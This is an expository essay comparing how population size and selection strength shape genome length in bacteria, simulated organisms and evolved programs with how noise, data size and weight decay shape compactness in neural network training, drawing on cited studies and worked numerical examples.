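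### Two kinds of small bacterial genome

In 2009, Kuo and colleagues compared 42 pairs of bacterial genomes and found the reverse of the simple rule, with smaller genomes where drift was stronger. Lynch counts this as support for his theory because mutations in bacteria are biased toward deletion. Whitney and colleagues object that earlier versions of the theory assumed a bias toward insertion in all organisms and predicted larger genomes under drift in bacteria too. They also found no trend among the seven bacteria in Lynch and Conery's data, and thought there were still too few laboratory measurements of the bias to settle whether the theory should predict larger or smaller bacterial genomes under drift.

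Small genomes occur in both endosymbionts and free-living ocean bacteria. The usual explanation is that drift shrank the genomes of endosymbionts, whose populations are small, while streamlining shrank those of ocean bacteria, which are extremely numerous.

*Accelerated evolution associated with genome reduction in a free-living prokaryote* (Dufresne, Garczarek and Partensky, 2005) argues that streamlining shrank the genome of the marine bacterium *Prochlorococcus*. One strain has lost about 31% of its ancestor's genome, while the endosymbiont *Buchnera* has lost about 77%. *Prochlorococcus* has kept the genes it needs to live independently, whereas *Buchnera* still devotes roughly a tenth of its genome to making amino acids for its host. The *Prochlorococcus* genome has also shifted toward the DNA letters A and T. An A–T pair contains seven nitrogen atoms and a G–C pair eight, so this shift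 could save nitrogen, which is scarce at the ocean surface.

However, endosymbionts show some of the same changes. Their genomes are rich in A and T and have lost DNA repair genes, and their proteins have evolved quickly. A small genome with these features could therefore come from either process.

The contrast in population size is also less certain than it looks. *Prochlorococcus* often exceeds 100,000 cells per millilitre of seawater, but Zhang and colleagues report an effective population size (Ne) of only about 17 million for one of its main living groups. That is roughly a tenth of the Ne of several marine bacteria with larger genomes, though still well above the 788,000 they give for *Mesoplasma florum*, a host-dependent bacterium. However, the size of the population when the genome shrank, hundreds of millions of years ago, matters most.

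### Did early *Prochlorococcus* shrink through selection or drift?

Two research groups studied the same early branch of the *Prochlorococcus* family tree and reached opposite conclusions. Sun and Blanchard (2014), in *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus*, compared 12 *Prochlorococcus* genomes with those of six strains of its closest relative, *Synechococcus*. They reconstructed which genes the ancestors had and found that much of the gene loss happened on two early branches. On the second of these, dN/dS was about 0.001, compared with about 0.08 on most other *Prochlorococcus* branches and 0.23 in *Synechococcus*. A ratio this low suggests that selection was removing almost every harmful protein change.

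Sun and Blanchard also found that the genes *Prochlorococcus* lost have a higher dN/dS in *Synechococcus* than the genes it kept, which suggests that the lost genes mattered less. They conclude that a growing population made selection more effective, and that selection then removed genes whose small benefits did not outweigh the burden of carrying them.

However, the ratio may not be reliable over such a long time. Dufresne and colleagues tried to calculate it from four genomes and found that silent sites had changed more than twice on average between each pair. Later changes had overwritten earlier ones, so they abandoned the calculation. Sun and Blanchard's additional genomes and more detailed tree help, but the decisive branch is very old.

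Zhang and colleagues avoided silent sites by comparing two kinds of protein change. A radical change replaces an amino acid with a chemically different one, and a conservative change replaces it with a similar one. Radical changes usually do more harm, so a rise in the ratio of radical to conservative changes suggests that selection has weakened. They found such a rise on the branch where the genome shrank. To estimate how small the population must have been, they simulated bacteria with different values of Ne. The ratio rose only when Ne fell to 10,000–100,000 or lower, which is at or below the level of endosymbionts.

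They date the shrinkage to a period when ice covered most of the planet. *Prochlorococcus* lives in warm water, so it may have survived only in scattered refuges, such as channels of brine in sea ice. In their reconstruction, it lost many genes and gained very few at that time, as they would expect if isolated cells rarely exchanged DNA.

This evidence is also indirect. The estimate of Ne depends on the harm assigned to each change in the simulation. The shift toward A and T, which changed the proteins' composition, might also have affected the ratio of radical to conservative changes. The case for drift is somewhat stronger because it doesn't rely on silent sites that have changed many times, but neither side has measured the ancient population.

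Drift could also have shrunk the genome and selection then kept it small, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. They do not extend their conclusion to SAR11, another abundant group of ocean bacteria with small genomes. SAR11 exchanges DNA much more often, which makes selection more effective, so streamlining remains a better possible explanation there.

### How far the rule can serve as a premise

Population size alone is a poor guide to the length of a species' genome. In the two largest corrected comparisons of animals, it had no detectable effect in the predicted direction, and among bacteria, the smallest genomes belong to species in which drift is strong. The proxies are too crude to rule out a modest effect, or a large one that acted on a few occasions long ago. But the comparative evidence doesn't establish that stronger selection generally produces leaner genomes.

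It is safer to claim only that, all else being equal, a slightly harmful addition is less likely to persist where selection is strong relative to chance. The theory supports this directly, and Lewin and Eyre-Walker's protein data agree with it. To predict whether a whole system will shrink or grow, we also need to know how fast new material arises, how easily it disappears without selection, and how much harm it does. We would need the same information about training to make a prediction about neural networks by analogy.

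## What happens when experimenters set the population size themselves?

In living species, population size varies with body size, generation time, mutation rate and much else, so its effect is hard to isolate. In simulated evolution, an experimenter can start many populations from the same ancestor, change only the population size in some of them, and use the rest as controls. The computer also records the ancestors, so experimenters don't have to infer past selection from traces in modern genomes.

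*In silico experimental evolution* (Batut, Parsons and colleagues, 2013) points out that even laboratory bacteria don't allow such clean comparisons. In a long-running experiment with *E. coli*, for example, half of the populations soon evolved much higher mutation rates. The drawback of simulated organisms is that they have only the features their programmers gave them. A simulation can show that a cause is enough to produce an effect under stated rules, but not that it did so in nature.

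### Population size in Aevol

Aevol is a simulator of bacteria-like organisms. Each genome is a circular string of 0s and 1s, with signals that mark where genes start and stop. The program converts each gene into a triangle, adds the triangles together, and compares the resulting curve with a target. Organisms whose curves are closer to the target leave more offspring. DNA between the genes does not affect the curve, and a longer genome takes no extra time or food to copy, so surplus DNA can do harm only through mutation.

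*Genome Streamlining* reports experiments with five founders that first evolved for 10 million generations in populations of 1,024. Their genomes averaged about 14,000 base pairs, of which 69% were coding. The researchers then varied the population size from 64 to 16,384 and the mutation rate from its original value to 16 times that value. Under almost every set of conditions, they started ten new populations from each founder and ran them for 2 million generations.

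At the original mutation rate, a fourfold increase in population size raised the coding share to about 80%, and a sixteenfold increase raised it to about 88%. Almost all of the change came from the loss of non-coding DNA. In smaller populations, drift added non-coding DNA, and in populations of 64 it also removed some coding DNA.

Raising the mutation rate by the same factors produced the same coding shares, but the genomes lost coding DNA too. The table gives approximate sizes in base pairs, with the coding and non-coding parts calculated from the reported totals and shares.

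| Population | Mutation rate | Total | Coding | Non-coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (founders) | original | 14,000 | 9,700 | 4,400 |
| 16,384 | original | 11,300 | 9,800 | 1,500 |
| 1,024 | 4 times higher | 11,300 | 9,000 | 2,300 |
| 64 | 16 times higher | 7,600 | 4,800 | 2,800 |

The coding share depended almost entirely on the product of population size and mutation rate. The founders and the populations of 64 in the last row have the same product, and their coding shares were similar (69% and 63%), although one genome was nearly twice as long as the other. Luiselli and colleagues found the same dependence in their mathematical model. They compared the model's predictions with data from 129 species, and the broad trend matched. This is a weak test because the rate of large structural mutations is unknown in most species, and they assumed that it equals the rate of single-letter changes.

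The researchers repeated part of the experiment with biased mutation. Founders that evolved with twice as many large deletions as duplications had genomes of about 11,600 base pairs, and those with the opposite bias had about 16,400. With either bias, genomes lost non-coding DNA after a fourfold increase in population size and gained it after a fourfold decrease. A moderate deletion bias therefore did not make genomes shrink under drift, although biologists often suppose that it does in bacteria.

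### Selection for faithful copying

Selection removed non-coding DNA in these runs because large mutations that start in it can damage genes in later generations. The researchers measured each organism's robustness, the share of its offspring with exactly its own fitness. An organism with extra non-coding DNA is just as fit as its neighbours, but slightly more of its descendants are damaged. Larger populations evolved higher fitness and robustness because selection could act on smaller differences in each.

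Robustness to mutation mattered more after a sudden rise in the mutation rate. The share of the founders' offspring with the same fitness as their parent fell from 92% at the original rate to 71% at four times that rate and 26% at sixteen times. At the highest rate, only lineages whose genomes shrank quickly survived, even though they lost useful genes and became less fit. Their fitness later recovered while the coding part of the genome continued to shrink, probably because the genomes evolved more compact arrangements such as overlapping genes.

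Batut and colleagues had earlier used Aevol to change the strength of selection while keeping the population at 1,000. The strength setting determines how steeply an organism's expected number of offspring falls as its curve departs from the target. They ran four populations for 300,000 generations at a setting of 750, then replayed the second half of each run at a weaker setting of 250. The genomes shrank by 35%, from about 11,800 to 7,700 base pairs, though they should have grown if weaker selection simply let surplus DNA accumulate. The non-coding part fell by 55% and the number of genes by 15%.

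Their explanation again involves faithful copying. For a lineage to last, its members must leave on average at least one undamaged descendant each. Suppose that under strong selection the best organism has four offspring. Its lineage can then survive damage to three of them. If weaker selection reduces the number to two, the lineage can survive damage to only one, so lineages with shorter genomes, which are less likely to be damaged in copying, are more likely to last.

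The result probably depends on a very high mutation rate. The published settings imply about 2.5 mutations per reproduction for a genome of 11,800 base pairs, compared with about 0.1 for the founders in *Genome Streamlining*. Batut and colleagues present their four runs as a demonstration and call for more thorough tests. Even so, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that weaker selection always leaves more unused material.

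The genes that disappeared under weaker selection were mostly those with the smallest effects, and the genomes ended up with fewer genes that each did more. Stronger selection had kept more small refinements, which is closer to an accumulation of working special cases than to one compact solution.

The two Aevol studies also bear on the dispute about *Prochlorococcus*. Its reduced strains have genomes about 32% shorter than their unreduced relatives, with 55% less non-coding DNA. Weaker selection produced nearly the same pattern in the 2013 runs, but *Genome Streamlining* attributes the pattern to a larger population combined with a slightly higher mutation rate. We therefore can't determine from a short, dense genome which of these causes produced it.

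### Two routes to a longer genome in Avida

Avida simulates short computer programs that copy themselves. They compete for processing time and get more of it by performing logical operations on numbers. Longer programs take longer to copy, so length is itself a disadvantage.

LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, started with a program and removed the 85 instructions that did nothing, leaving 15. They then evolved 100 populations of this shortened program at each of four sizes (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 individuals) for 250,000 generations. The programs grew at every population size, but grew most in the smallest and largest populations. Their median length was 35 instructions in the surviving populations of 10 and 36 in the populations of 10,000. In further runs, the median was lowest in populations of about 50.

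Genomes grew for different reasons in small and large populations. In populations of fewer than 100, many of the insertions that reached fixation were slightly harmful, but their disadvantage was too small for selection to overcome random drift. In the largest populations, usually all the insertions that reached fixation were beneficial. Selection was strong enough to remove harmful insertions, and it favoured the rare ones whose benefits outweighed the extra copying time.

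Some of the surplus in small populations later became useful. The surviving populations of 10 could perform a median of four logical operations, compared with one in populations of 1,000 or 10,000. But 47 of the 100 populations of 10 had died out, because their growing genomes accumulated harmful mutations. Longer genomes also mutated more, which sped up the search for new operations. When LaBar and Adami fixed the number of mutations per genome, none of the small populations died out, and the median fell to two operations, still more than in any of the larger populations.

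They also tested whether large populations needed immediately useful insertions to evolve long genomes and new operations. In one set of runs, every inserted instruction was a blank that did nothing until a later mutation changed it, and large populations still evolved both. In another set, deletions were nine times as common as insertions. Small populations lost their advantage, and median genome length rose steadily with population size, the reverse of what streamlining would produce.

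The different starting points help explain why large populations shed DNA in Aevol but gained it in Avida. The Aevol founders were already well adapted and almost a third of their DNA was non-coding, so they had little room to improve and a lot of DNA they could lose. The Avida ancestor had no spare DNA and could not perform any of the rewarded operations. Stronger selection can therefore make a system longer while it is still acquiring abilities, even if extra length is a disadvantage in itself.

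### Programs that swell under selection

Genetic programming uses simulated evolution to produce programs that solve a practical task. A common version represents each program as a tree of operations. The computer scores the programs, selects the better ones as parents, and makes new programs by swapping branches between two parents (crossover) or by replacing a branch with a random one (mutation).

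The programs tend to grow far beyond what their tasks require. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) gives a standard definition of this bloat: "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) compared runs with and without selection for fitness, using programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail, and found that selection caused the growth. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, cite Tackett's 1994 finding that average growth was proportional to selection pressure.

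Langdon and Poli say this happens because long versions of a program far outnumber short ones. Suppose three different snippets, such as "+ 0" or "× 1", can be added to a program without changing its output. There are then 3 versions with one snippet, 9 with two, and 59,049 with ten. Once improvements become rare, most successful offspring only match the fitness of existing programs, and a search that accepts any version with the same score will tend to move toward longer ones.

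Another explanation is that unused code protects working code. Suppose a program has 20 working parts and crossover changes one part at random. Without unused code, every crossover changes a working part. With 80 unused parts added, only one in five does. Most changes to working parts are harmful, so the longer program is more likely to leave offspring as good as itself. The protection also makes improvements less likely.

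Two other mechanisms may contribute. Useless code can spread when crossover copies it along with a useful branch next to it. Crossover also produces many very short programs, and if these are too short to perform well, selection removes them and leaves the longer ones. Banzhaf and Bakurov review evidence for all four explanations, which are compatible with one another.

Protection in genetic programming and robustness in Aevol both preserve fitness in the next generation, but protection favours longer programs while robustness favours shorter genomes. This is probably because the number of mutations scales differently with length. In Aevol, each additional base pair brings additional mutations, some of which extend into genes. In genetic programming, an offspring typically undergoes one crossover or mutation regardless of its length, so unused code makes that change less likely to hit working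 code. Whether selection favours unused material therefore depends on how variation arises.

Banzhaf and Bakurov measured how much of a bloated program is needed to produce its outputs. They evolved programs for five prediction tasks without limiting their size, then compared the outputs of all the branches in each program. Where two branches gave the same outputs on the training data, they replaced the larger with the smaller. This made the programs two to three times shorter without changing their behavior on that data. The needed part also grew during evolution, though much more slowly than the whole program.

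They then merged branches whose outputs were similar but not identical. This made the programs 10 to 20 times shorter than the originals, but the best programs became less accurate. Much of the code that survived exact simplification was therefore making small contributions. The bloat in these programs was unused code, and the working code included many small refinements.

### A direct penalty on length

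Programmers control bloat with parsimony pressure, favouring shorter programs during selection. In the mildest form, length matters only when two programs have equal scores, and the shorter one then wins. This works against unused code, but it protects any code that improves the score, however slightly. Another method treats score and length as equal objectives. It discards a program only if another program is better on one objective and at least as good on the other. This leaves a range of programs, from short and crude to long and accurate.

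A third method subtracts a penalty from the score for each part of the program. If the penalty is c per part, a branch with n parts survives in the long run only if it improves the score by more than c × n. For example, suppose a ten-part branch handles one rare case and raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If the penalty is 0.01 points per part, the program loses 0.1 points for the branch, which is worth keeping. If it is 0.05 points per part, the total penalty is 0.5 points, and selection favours programs without the branch.

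The size of the length penalty therefore determines which code selection removes. Even a tiny penalty works against unused code, while a larger one also removes working special cases that help too rarely or too little to outweigh the penalty on their length. A larger penalty may also favour replacing several special cases with one general rule, if such a rule exists and the search can find it. If not, a heavy penalty makes the program worse.

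### Networks that pay for their connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested how penalizing size affects small neural networks. The networks evolved through random mutation and selection instead of gradient descent. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right. The task has two natural parts, since a network can examine each side separately and then combine the answers.

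In one treatment, selection depended only on performance. In the other, selection also favoured networks with shorter and fewer connections, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time. Each treatment had 50 trials of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in each population.

The researchers measured modularity, the degree to which connections fall within separate clusters instead of between them. Median modularity was 0.18 with selection for performance alone and 0.42 with the connection cost, where zero is the level expected by chance. The inputs from the left and right sides fell into separate clusters in 56% of trials with the connection cost and in none without it. The networks with the connection cost also performed better, with a median score of 100% compared with 98% for the others, perhaps because they had fewer connections to adjust.

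Selection for performance alone did not favour modular networks, because many non-modular networks were just as accurate. A separate search found perfect networks at almost every level of modularity, but those with the least wiring were all highly modular. When mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, the networks neither had fewer connections nor became modular, because selection still favoured networks that kept their connections.

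Networks evolved with a connection cost adapted faster when the task changed. The researchers took networks from both treatments that performed the original task perfectly, then changed the task from detecting patterns on both sides to detecting a pattern on either side. Networks with the connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, and the others took 65. When the task order was reversed, the medians were 12 and about 220. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that, among networks that also learn during their lifetimes, those with a connection cost learned new associations faster and performed better over several simulated years.

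In earlier simulations, a changing task also produced modules without a connection cost, when the goal switched repeatedly between different combinations of the same sub-problems. Clune and colleagues found that switching the goal at the most favourable rate produced about as much modularity as a connection cost, but switching it slowly produced less. Combining goal switching with a connection cost produced more than either alone. A suitable variety of tasks may therefore favour compact structure, but the tasks in these experiments shared parts that a network could reuse.

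*The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to problems that a network can solve in stages. In its main problem, a network could check four pairs of inputs, combine the four results into two, and combine those into one answer. Networks with a connection cost tended to work in these stages, while networks without the cost mixed all the inputs together in the first layer. The two groups had similar final scores, so performance alone would not have revealed the difference.

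Part of the effect comes from sparseness. Mengistu and colleagues generated random networks that performed no task and found that those with fewer connections were more modular and hierarchical. But sparseness alone does not explain why so many internal units in the evolved networks computed the correct answers to sub-problems. The penalty on connections seems to have led evolution toward simple networks, and the simple networks that divided the problem correctly also scored well.

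These networks were tiny, and the researchers chose most of the problems because they could be divided into parts. When Clune and colleagues used a task that needed all eight pixels at once, the connection cost still increased modularity, but by less. None of the networks had to represent an outcome or choose actions to reach it, so the experiments are evidence about compact procedures, not goals.

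### Selection strength and the cost of size

The simulations gave different results on whether stronger selection produces leaner systems. The difference is easier to understand if we write an addition's selection coefficient as s = b − c, where b is its benefit and c is its harm. The harm includes any effect on later generations, and is negative if the addition protects working parts. In a larger population, selection can act on values of s closer to zero, whether positive or negative. In the main Aevol experiments, non-coding DNA had no benefit and was slightly harmful, so large populations lost it. In Avida, the benefit of some additions outweighed the extra copying time, so large populations gained them. In genetic programming, unused code could have a positive s because it protected the working code.

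Stronger selection for performance therefore gives no general reason to expect a compact system. It can remove unused material if that material is harmful, but it also preserves special cases with smaller and smaller benefits. Under an explicit penalty on size, an addition is favoured only if its benefit outweighs the penalty. This favours a general procedure over a set of special cases when the procedure does the same work with fewer parts. The nearest counterpart in network training is weight decay.

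## What in network training corresponds to population size and selection strength?

Evolution and training both change a system through many small, noisy steps that tend to improve a score. Predicting one from the other requires identifying what in training corresponds to the effective population size (Ne) and the selection coefficient (s). The most exact comparison comes from statistical physics, where temperature determines how strongly random motion competes with matter's tendency to settle into low-energy states.

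### Population size as an inverse temperature

*The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) calculates how an evolving population divides its time among the possible versions of a gene. If version B has an advantage of s over version A, the fixation formula implies that a mutation from A to B is about e^(2Ne·s) times as likely to reach fixation as the reverse mutation. In the long run, the population must change from A to B as often as it changes back, so if both mutations arise equally often, it must spend e^(2Ne·s) times as long with B as with A. When s is 0.000001, this ratio is 1.02 when Ne is 10,000, 7.4 when Ne is 1 million, and about 485 million when Ne is 10 million.

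For any number of versions, the share of time that the population spends with version g is

π(g) ∝ π₀(g) · e^(2Ne · ln f(g))

where f(g) is the version's fitness and π₀(g) is the share of time it would have under mutation alone. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, show that a wide range of population models lead to this form, at least approximately. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a system at a given temperature. The negative logarithm of fitness takes the place of energy, and 2Ne takes the place of inverse temperature. A small population is "hot" and wanders among good and bad versions, while a large one is "cold" and stays close to the best.

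The factor π₀ matters because there are usually more ways to be slightly worse than to be best. Suppose a gene has one lean version and 1,000 versions with some surplus DNA, each with a fitness disadvantage of 0.000001, and mutation produces all the versions equally often. A population with an Ne of 1 million would then carry a version with surplus DNA about 135 times as often as the lean version. With an Ne of 10 million, it would carry surplus DNA only two millionths of the time. Sella and Hirsh call the quantity that combines fitness with the number of available versions "free fitness", by analogy with free energy in physics.

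The formula assumes a constant environment and mutations so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arises. For a stretch of 1,000 base pairs in a population of 1 million, Manhart and colleagues' condition requires a mutation rate below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ per base pair. That is less than a third of the average rate per cell division that Lynch and Conery used. The result is therefore more reliable for short stretches of DNA than for whole genomes.

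### The temperature of gradient descent

Training has a rough counterpart to temperature because each update uses only a batch of examples. If the gradients of single examples have variance V, the average over a batch of B examples has variance V/B. Multiplying by the step size, η, gives each update a random part with variance η²V/B. Training takes about 1/η steps to cover a unit of distance, so the noise per unit of distance is ηV/B.

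*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025) accordingly treats the learning rate η (the step size) divided by the batch size B as the temperature of training. A learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 100 examples give a temperature of 0.001, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. On this view, the counterpart of Ne is B/η, so larger batches or smaller steps correspond to a larger population. In one region of the settings that Park and colleagues explored, random fluctuations prevented their networks from learning at all, much as drift can overwhelm selection.

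The formula is only approximate. It describes a system in a steady state, whereas a network in training is usually still moving away from its random starting point. Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, examined a one-layer network that learns to separate two clouds of points. They derived the network's temperature by comparing how much the weights fluctuate with how strongly the weights respond to a small push. The temperature rose with the learning rate, as expected, but was highest at an intermediate batch size. This is probably partly because they summed the gradients in each batch instead of averaging them, so a smaller batch also produced a smaller step.

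Mignacco and Urbani also found that the temperature fell to zero once the network classified every training example correctly, because the examples then produced no gradient. Drift in a population never stops this way. They cite experiments in which gradient noise seemed to cause occasional large jumps, which the bell-shaped errors in the standard formula would almost never produce.

### How small a signal can training follow?

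Noise in a single update matters less over many updates because it partly cancels. Suppose the average gradient for a weight is g and the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation of σ. Over N examples, the average gradient contributes about Ng to the summed gradient, while noise contributes about σ√N. The average gradient dominates once N is well above (σ/g)². If g is a thousandth of σ, this takes more than a million examples, whatever the batch size.

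Selection's effect also grows relative to drift over time, but only while the population still has more than one version of a gene. Drift alone will carry one version to fixation within roughly Ne generations, so an advantage much smaller than 1/Ne doesn't have enough time to make a difference. In network training, a weight can always move back, so a long run can follow signals far weaker than the noise in one update.

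The limit then comes from the data. Repeated passes over the same examples average out the error from choosing batches, but they cannot remove the error that comes from the data set being a sample. Training therefore has two candidates for the role of Ne. B/η determines how noisy the path is, and the number of different examples, n, determines how much can be learned from the data.

### Equations that cover both processes

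A more general link starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to divide the change in an average trait into separate causes. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives from it a formula that covers natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods of learning:

Δθ = M·f + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the traits of a population or the weights of a network. The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to θ, and M determines how far θ moves in response. The term b includes momentum (a tendency to continue in the direction of earlier updates) and regularization such as weight decay. The last term, ξ, is noise.

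Selection strength corresponds to the force, but M works differently in the two processes. In a population, M measures how much a trait varies between individuals. Suppose carriers of a gene variant leave 2% more offspring than non-carriers. The variant's frequency rises by about 0.5 percentage points in one generation if half of the population carries it, but by only about 0.02 points if 1% does, although the advantage is the same. In basic gradient descent, M is the step size and is the same for every weight.

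Frank's formula gives gradient descent when all the individuals in a population are very similar. Fitness then changes almost linearly across the population, and the population's average moves along the slope. Some evolutionary algorithms for training networks use the same fact to estimate the gradient. They try many small random changes to the weights and combine them according to how well each performs. The estimate needs many trials because, in a network with a million weights, only about a thousandth of the length of a typical random change lies along the gradient.

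Frank describes his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It shows where selection, variation and noise enter each process, but because it fits almost every learning method, it can't predict which methods will produce compact solutions.

*Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (2022) shows that a model of a population whose members exchange genes is exactly a method of sampling from a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian learning assigns each hypothesis a prior probability before any data arrive, then reweights the hypotheses by how well they predicted the data to get their posterior probabilities. In this population model, the mutation rate and the population size together determine the factor that corresponds to the prior.

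Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* that Sella and Hirsh's link between population size and temperature depends on rare mutations and a constant environment. Their own scheme pairs Ne with the number of neurons in a network and has a separate "evolutionary temperature".

Population size therefore corresponds to inverse temperature in one scheme, to part of the prior in another and to the number of neurons in a third. Each choice may suit its own assumptions, but doubling the number of neurons should resemble doubling a population only under the third scheme, that of Vanchurin and colleagues. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the similar equations alone which quantity in training to vary.

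### Data against complexity

The closest match to Sella and Hirsh's formula is the Bayesian posterior itself. After n examples, the probability of a particular setting of the weights, w, is proportional to

φ(w) · e^(−n·L(w))

where φ is the prior and L is the average loss. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. It takes the place of negative log fitness, the prior takes the place of π₀, and the number of examples takes the place of 2Ne.

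Comparing two kinds of solution means adding up the probability of all the settings close to each. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe proved a formula for this total, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains. To a good approximation, each group of settings has a free energy of

F = n·L + λ·log n

and the group with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity. When calculated around one trained solution, it is the local learning coefficient.

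The second term reflects how precisely the data determine the weights. With n examples, settings whose losses differ by less than roughly 1/n cannot be told apart. The volume of settings within ε of the best loss shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, so the volume that remains plausible is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ·log n.

For a single weight w with loss w², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. Each additional weight that the data determine independently adds another ½, while a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. Interactions between weights can also keep λ low. For two weights a and b with loss a²b², λ is still ½, because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero.

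Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.110 and a λ of 50, while a complex one has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 500. The table gives their free energies for data sets of different sizes.

| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,561 | 5,605 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 11,576 | 15,756 | Simple |
| 600,000 | 66,665 | 66,652 | Complex |
| 1 million | 110,691 | 106,908 | Complex |

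The simple solution is more probable until there are just under 600,000 examples. Probability depends exponentially on free energy, so the change is sudden. In this example, about 1,000 further examples are enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 for the simple solution into odds of 100 to 1 against it. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, describe the same kind of transition between computer programs. A simple program that makes some mistakes can be more probable than a correct one when data are limited, then become less probable as more data arrive. They caution that smaller terms the formula omits may also matter.

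If the two solutions had the same loss, the simple one would always be favoured, by 450·log n. That is about 4,100 with 10,000 examples and 6,200 with 1 million. More data therefore favour the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well, but favour a more complex one if it fits better.

The formula also implies that a working special case that adds k to the learning coefficient is worth including only if it lowers the average loss by more than k·log n/n. For k = 5, this threshold is about 0.005 with 10,000 examples and 0.00007 with 1 million. It is the nearest equivalent of the drift barrier, and it falls almost as fast as 1/n. A large data set can therefore support special cases with tiny benefits, just as a large population can preserve such genes.

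Unused weights, however, do not increase λ, so the theory gives no reason to expect a network without them. It even favours solutions that leave many weights free to vary, which resembles Langdon and Poli's explanation of why evolved programs fill with useless code.

A low learning coefficient does not guarantee a short procedure either. Murfet and Troiani show that two programs with identical outputs can have different coefficients, and that error correction can limit a program's coefficient. The correcting code makes the program longer but reduces the damage from small faults in its instructions. Levine leaves open whether the lowest coefficient always goes with a mechanism that people can read from the weights.

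Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, which considers every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point and might never reach the most probable region. Levine lists the connection between the two as an open problem, but notes that others have derived gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. The example also compares separate data sets of different sizes, so it does not predict what happens during one training run, although some networks switch from memorised cases to a general rule late in training.

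### Where the correspondence fails

Gradient descent calculates a useful direction for all the weights at once, so it can improve thousands of special cases in the same update. In evolution, a useful mutation has to arise by chance in one individual, and it usually disappears before it can spread.

The difference is greatest for rules that rarely apply. Suppose a neuron handles a case that comes up once in 10,000 examples and stays silent the rest of the time. The other 9,999 examples produce no gradient for its incoming and outgoing weights, and therefore no noise. A million examples contain about 100 occurrences, which may be enough to learn from if they all push the weights the same way. Drift, by contrast, affects a gene in every generation, even if the gene is useful in only one out of 10,000. Gradient noise may therefore be a weaker barrier to context-bound heuristics than drift is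 to occasionally useful genes. Gradient noise could matter more in reinforcement learning, where the signal is often much sparser.

Ordinary training also keeps the number of weights fixed, while a genome can gain or lose DNA. All the weights are there from the start, set to random values, so a network cannot accumulate surplus material as a genome can. Its leanness has to mean something else, such as the share of neurons it uses or the size of the circuits that perform a task. Vanchurin and colleagues see junk DNA as a reservoir of possible adaptations. They measure how hard it is to bring a new variable into use, and note that conventional machine learning has no equivalent of this quantity.

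Without regularization, weights that don't affect the outputs also don't affect the loss. Their gradient is zero, so training leaves them unchanged. The mutational hazard hypothesis depends on surplus DNA being slightly harmful, but these weights do no harm at all, so stronger pressure to reduce the loss does not remove them.

Weight decay acts like the missing penalty c in s = b − c, because it shrinks weights that have no effect. It also shrinks the weights that handle a special case between the times that case comes up. If weights decay by 0.01% per step and each batch has 100 examples, a case that comes up once in 10,000 examples returns about every 100 steps, and its weights shrink by only 1% in the meantime. The weights for a case that comes up once in 100 million examples would decay for about a million steps and practically vanish. The benefit b therefore depends partly on how often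 a special case comes up.

Another objection is that the comparison pairs evolution with the wrong process. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, argues that evolution produced the brain's structure and its methods of learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a method of learning. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to learning within an animal's lifetime, and evolution corresponds to the choice of network design and training method. The researcher Steven Byrnes largely agreed in a reply. The objection seriously weakens arguments that infer the motives of trained networks from human evolution. It matters less for a comparison of how selection and noise affect small changes, because those effects also occur in organisms without brains, such as bacteria.

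### When noise makes networks simpler

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes a mechanism by which gradient noise pulls a network toward simpler versions of itself. Reasoning from animal genomes suggests the opposite, that noisier training should leave more clutter.

The mechanism depends on states that a network cannot leave during training. In most common designs, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient, so its weights stay at zero. Two neurons in the same layer with identical weights receive identical updates, so they remain identical and act as one neuron. Near either state, gradient noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it.

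Proportional noise tends to shrink whatever it acts on. Suppose it makes a small weight 50% larger in one step and 50% smaller in the next. The average percentage change is zero, but the weight ends up at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original size. In a continuous version, if reducing the loss makes the weight grow at rate μ and the noise has strength ζ, the logarithm of the weight changes at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2. If this rate is negative, the weight collapses to zero.

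For example, if μ is 0.01 and ζ is 0.2, the rate is −0.01, so the weight collapses even though a larger weight would reduce the loss. Quadrupling the batch size would cut ζ² to a quarter and raise the rate to 0.005, so the weight would grow. A larger learning rate has the opposite effect, because ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, the same ratio that defines the temperature.

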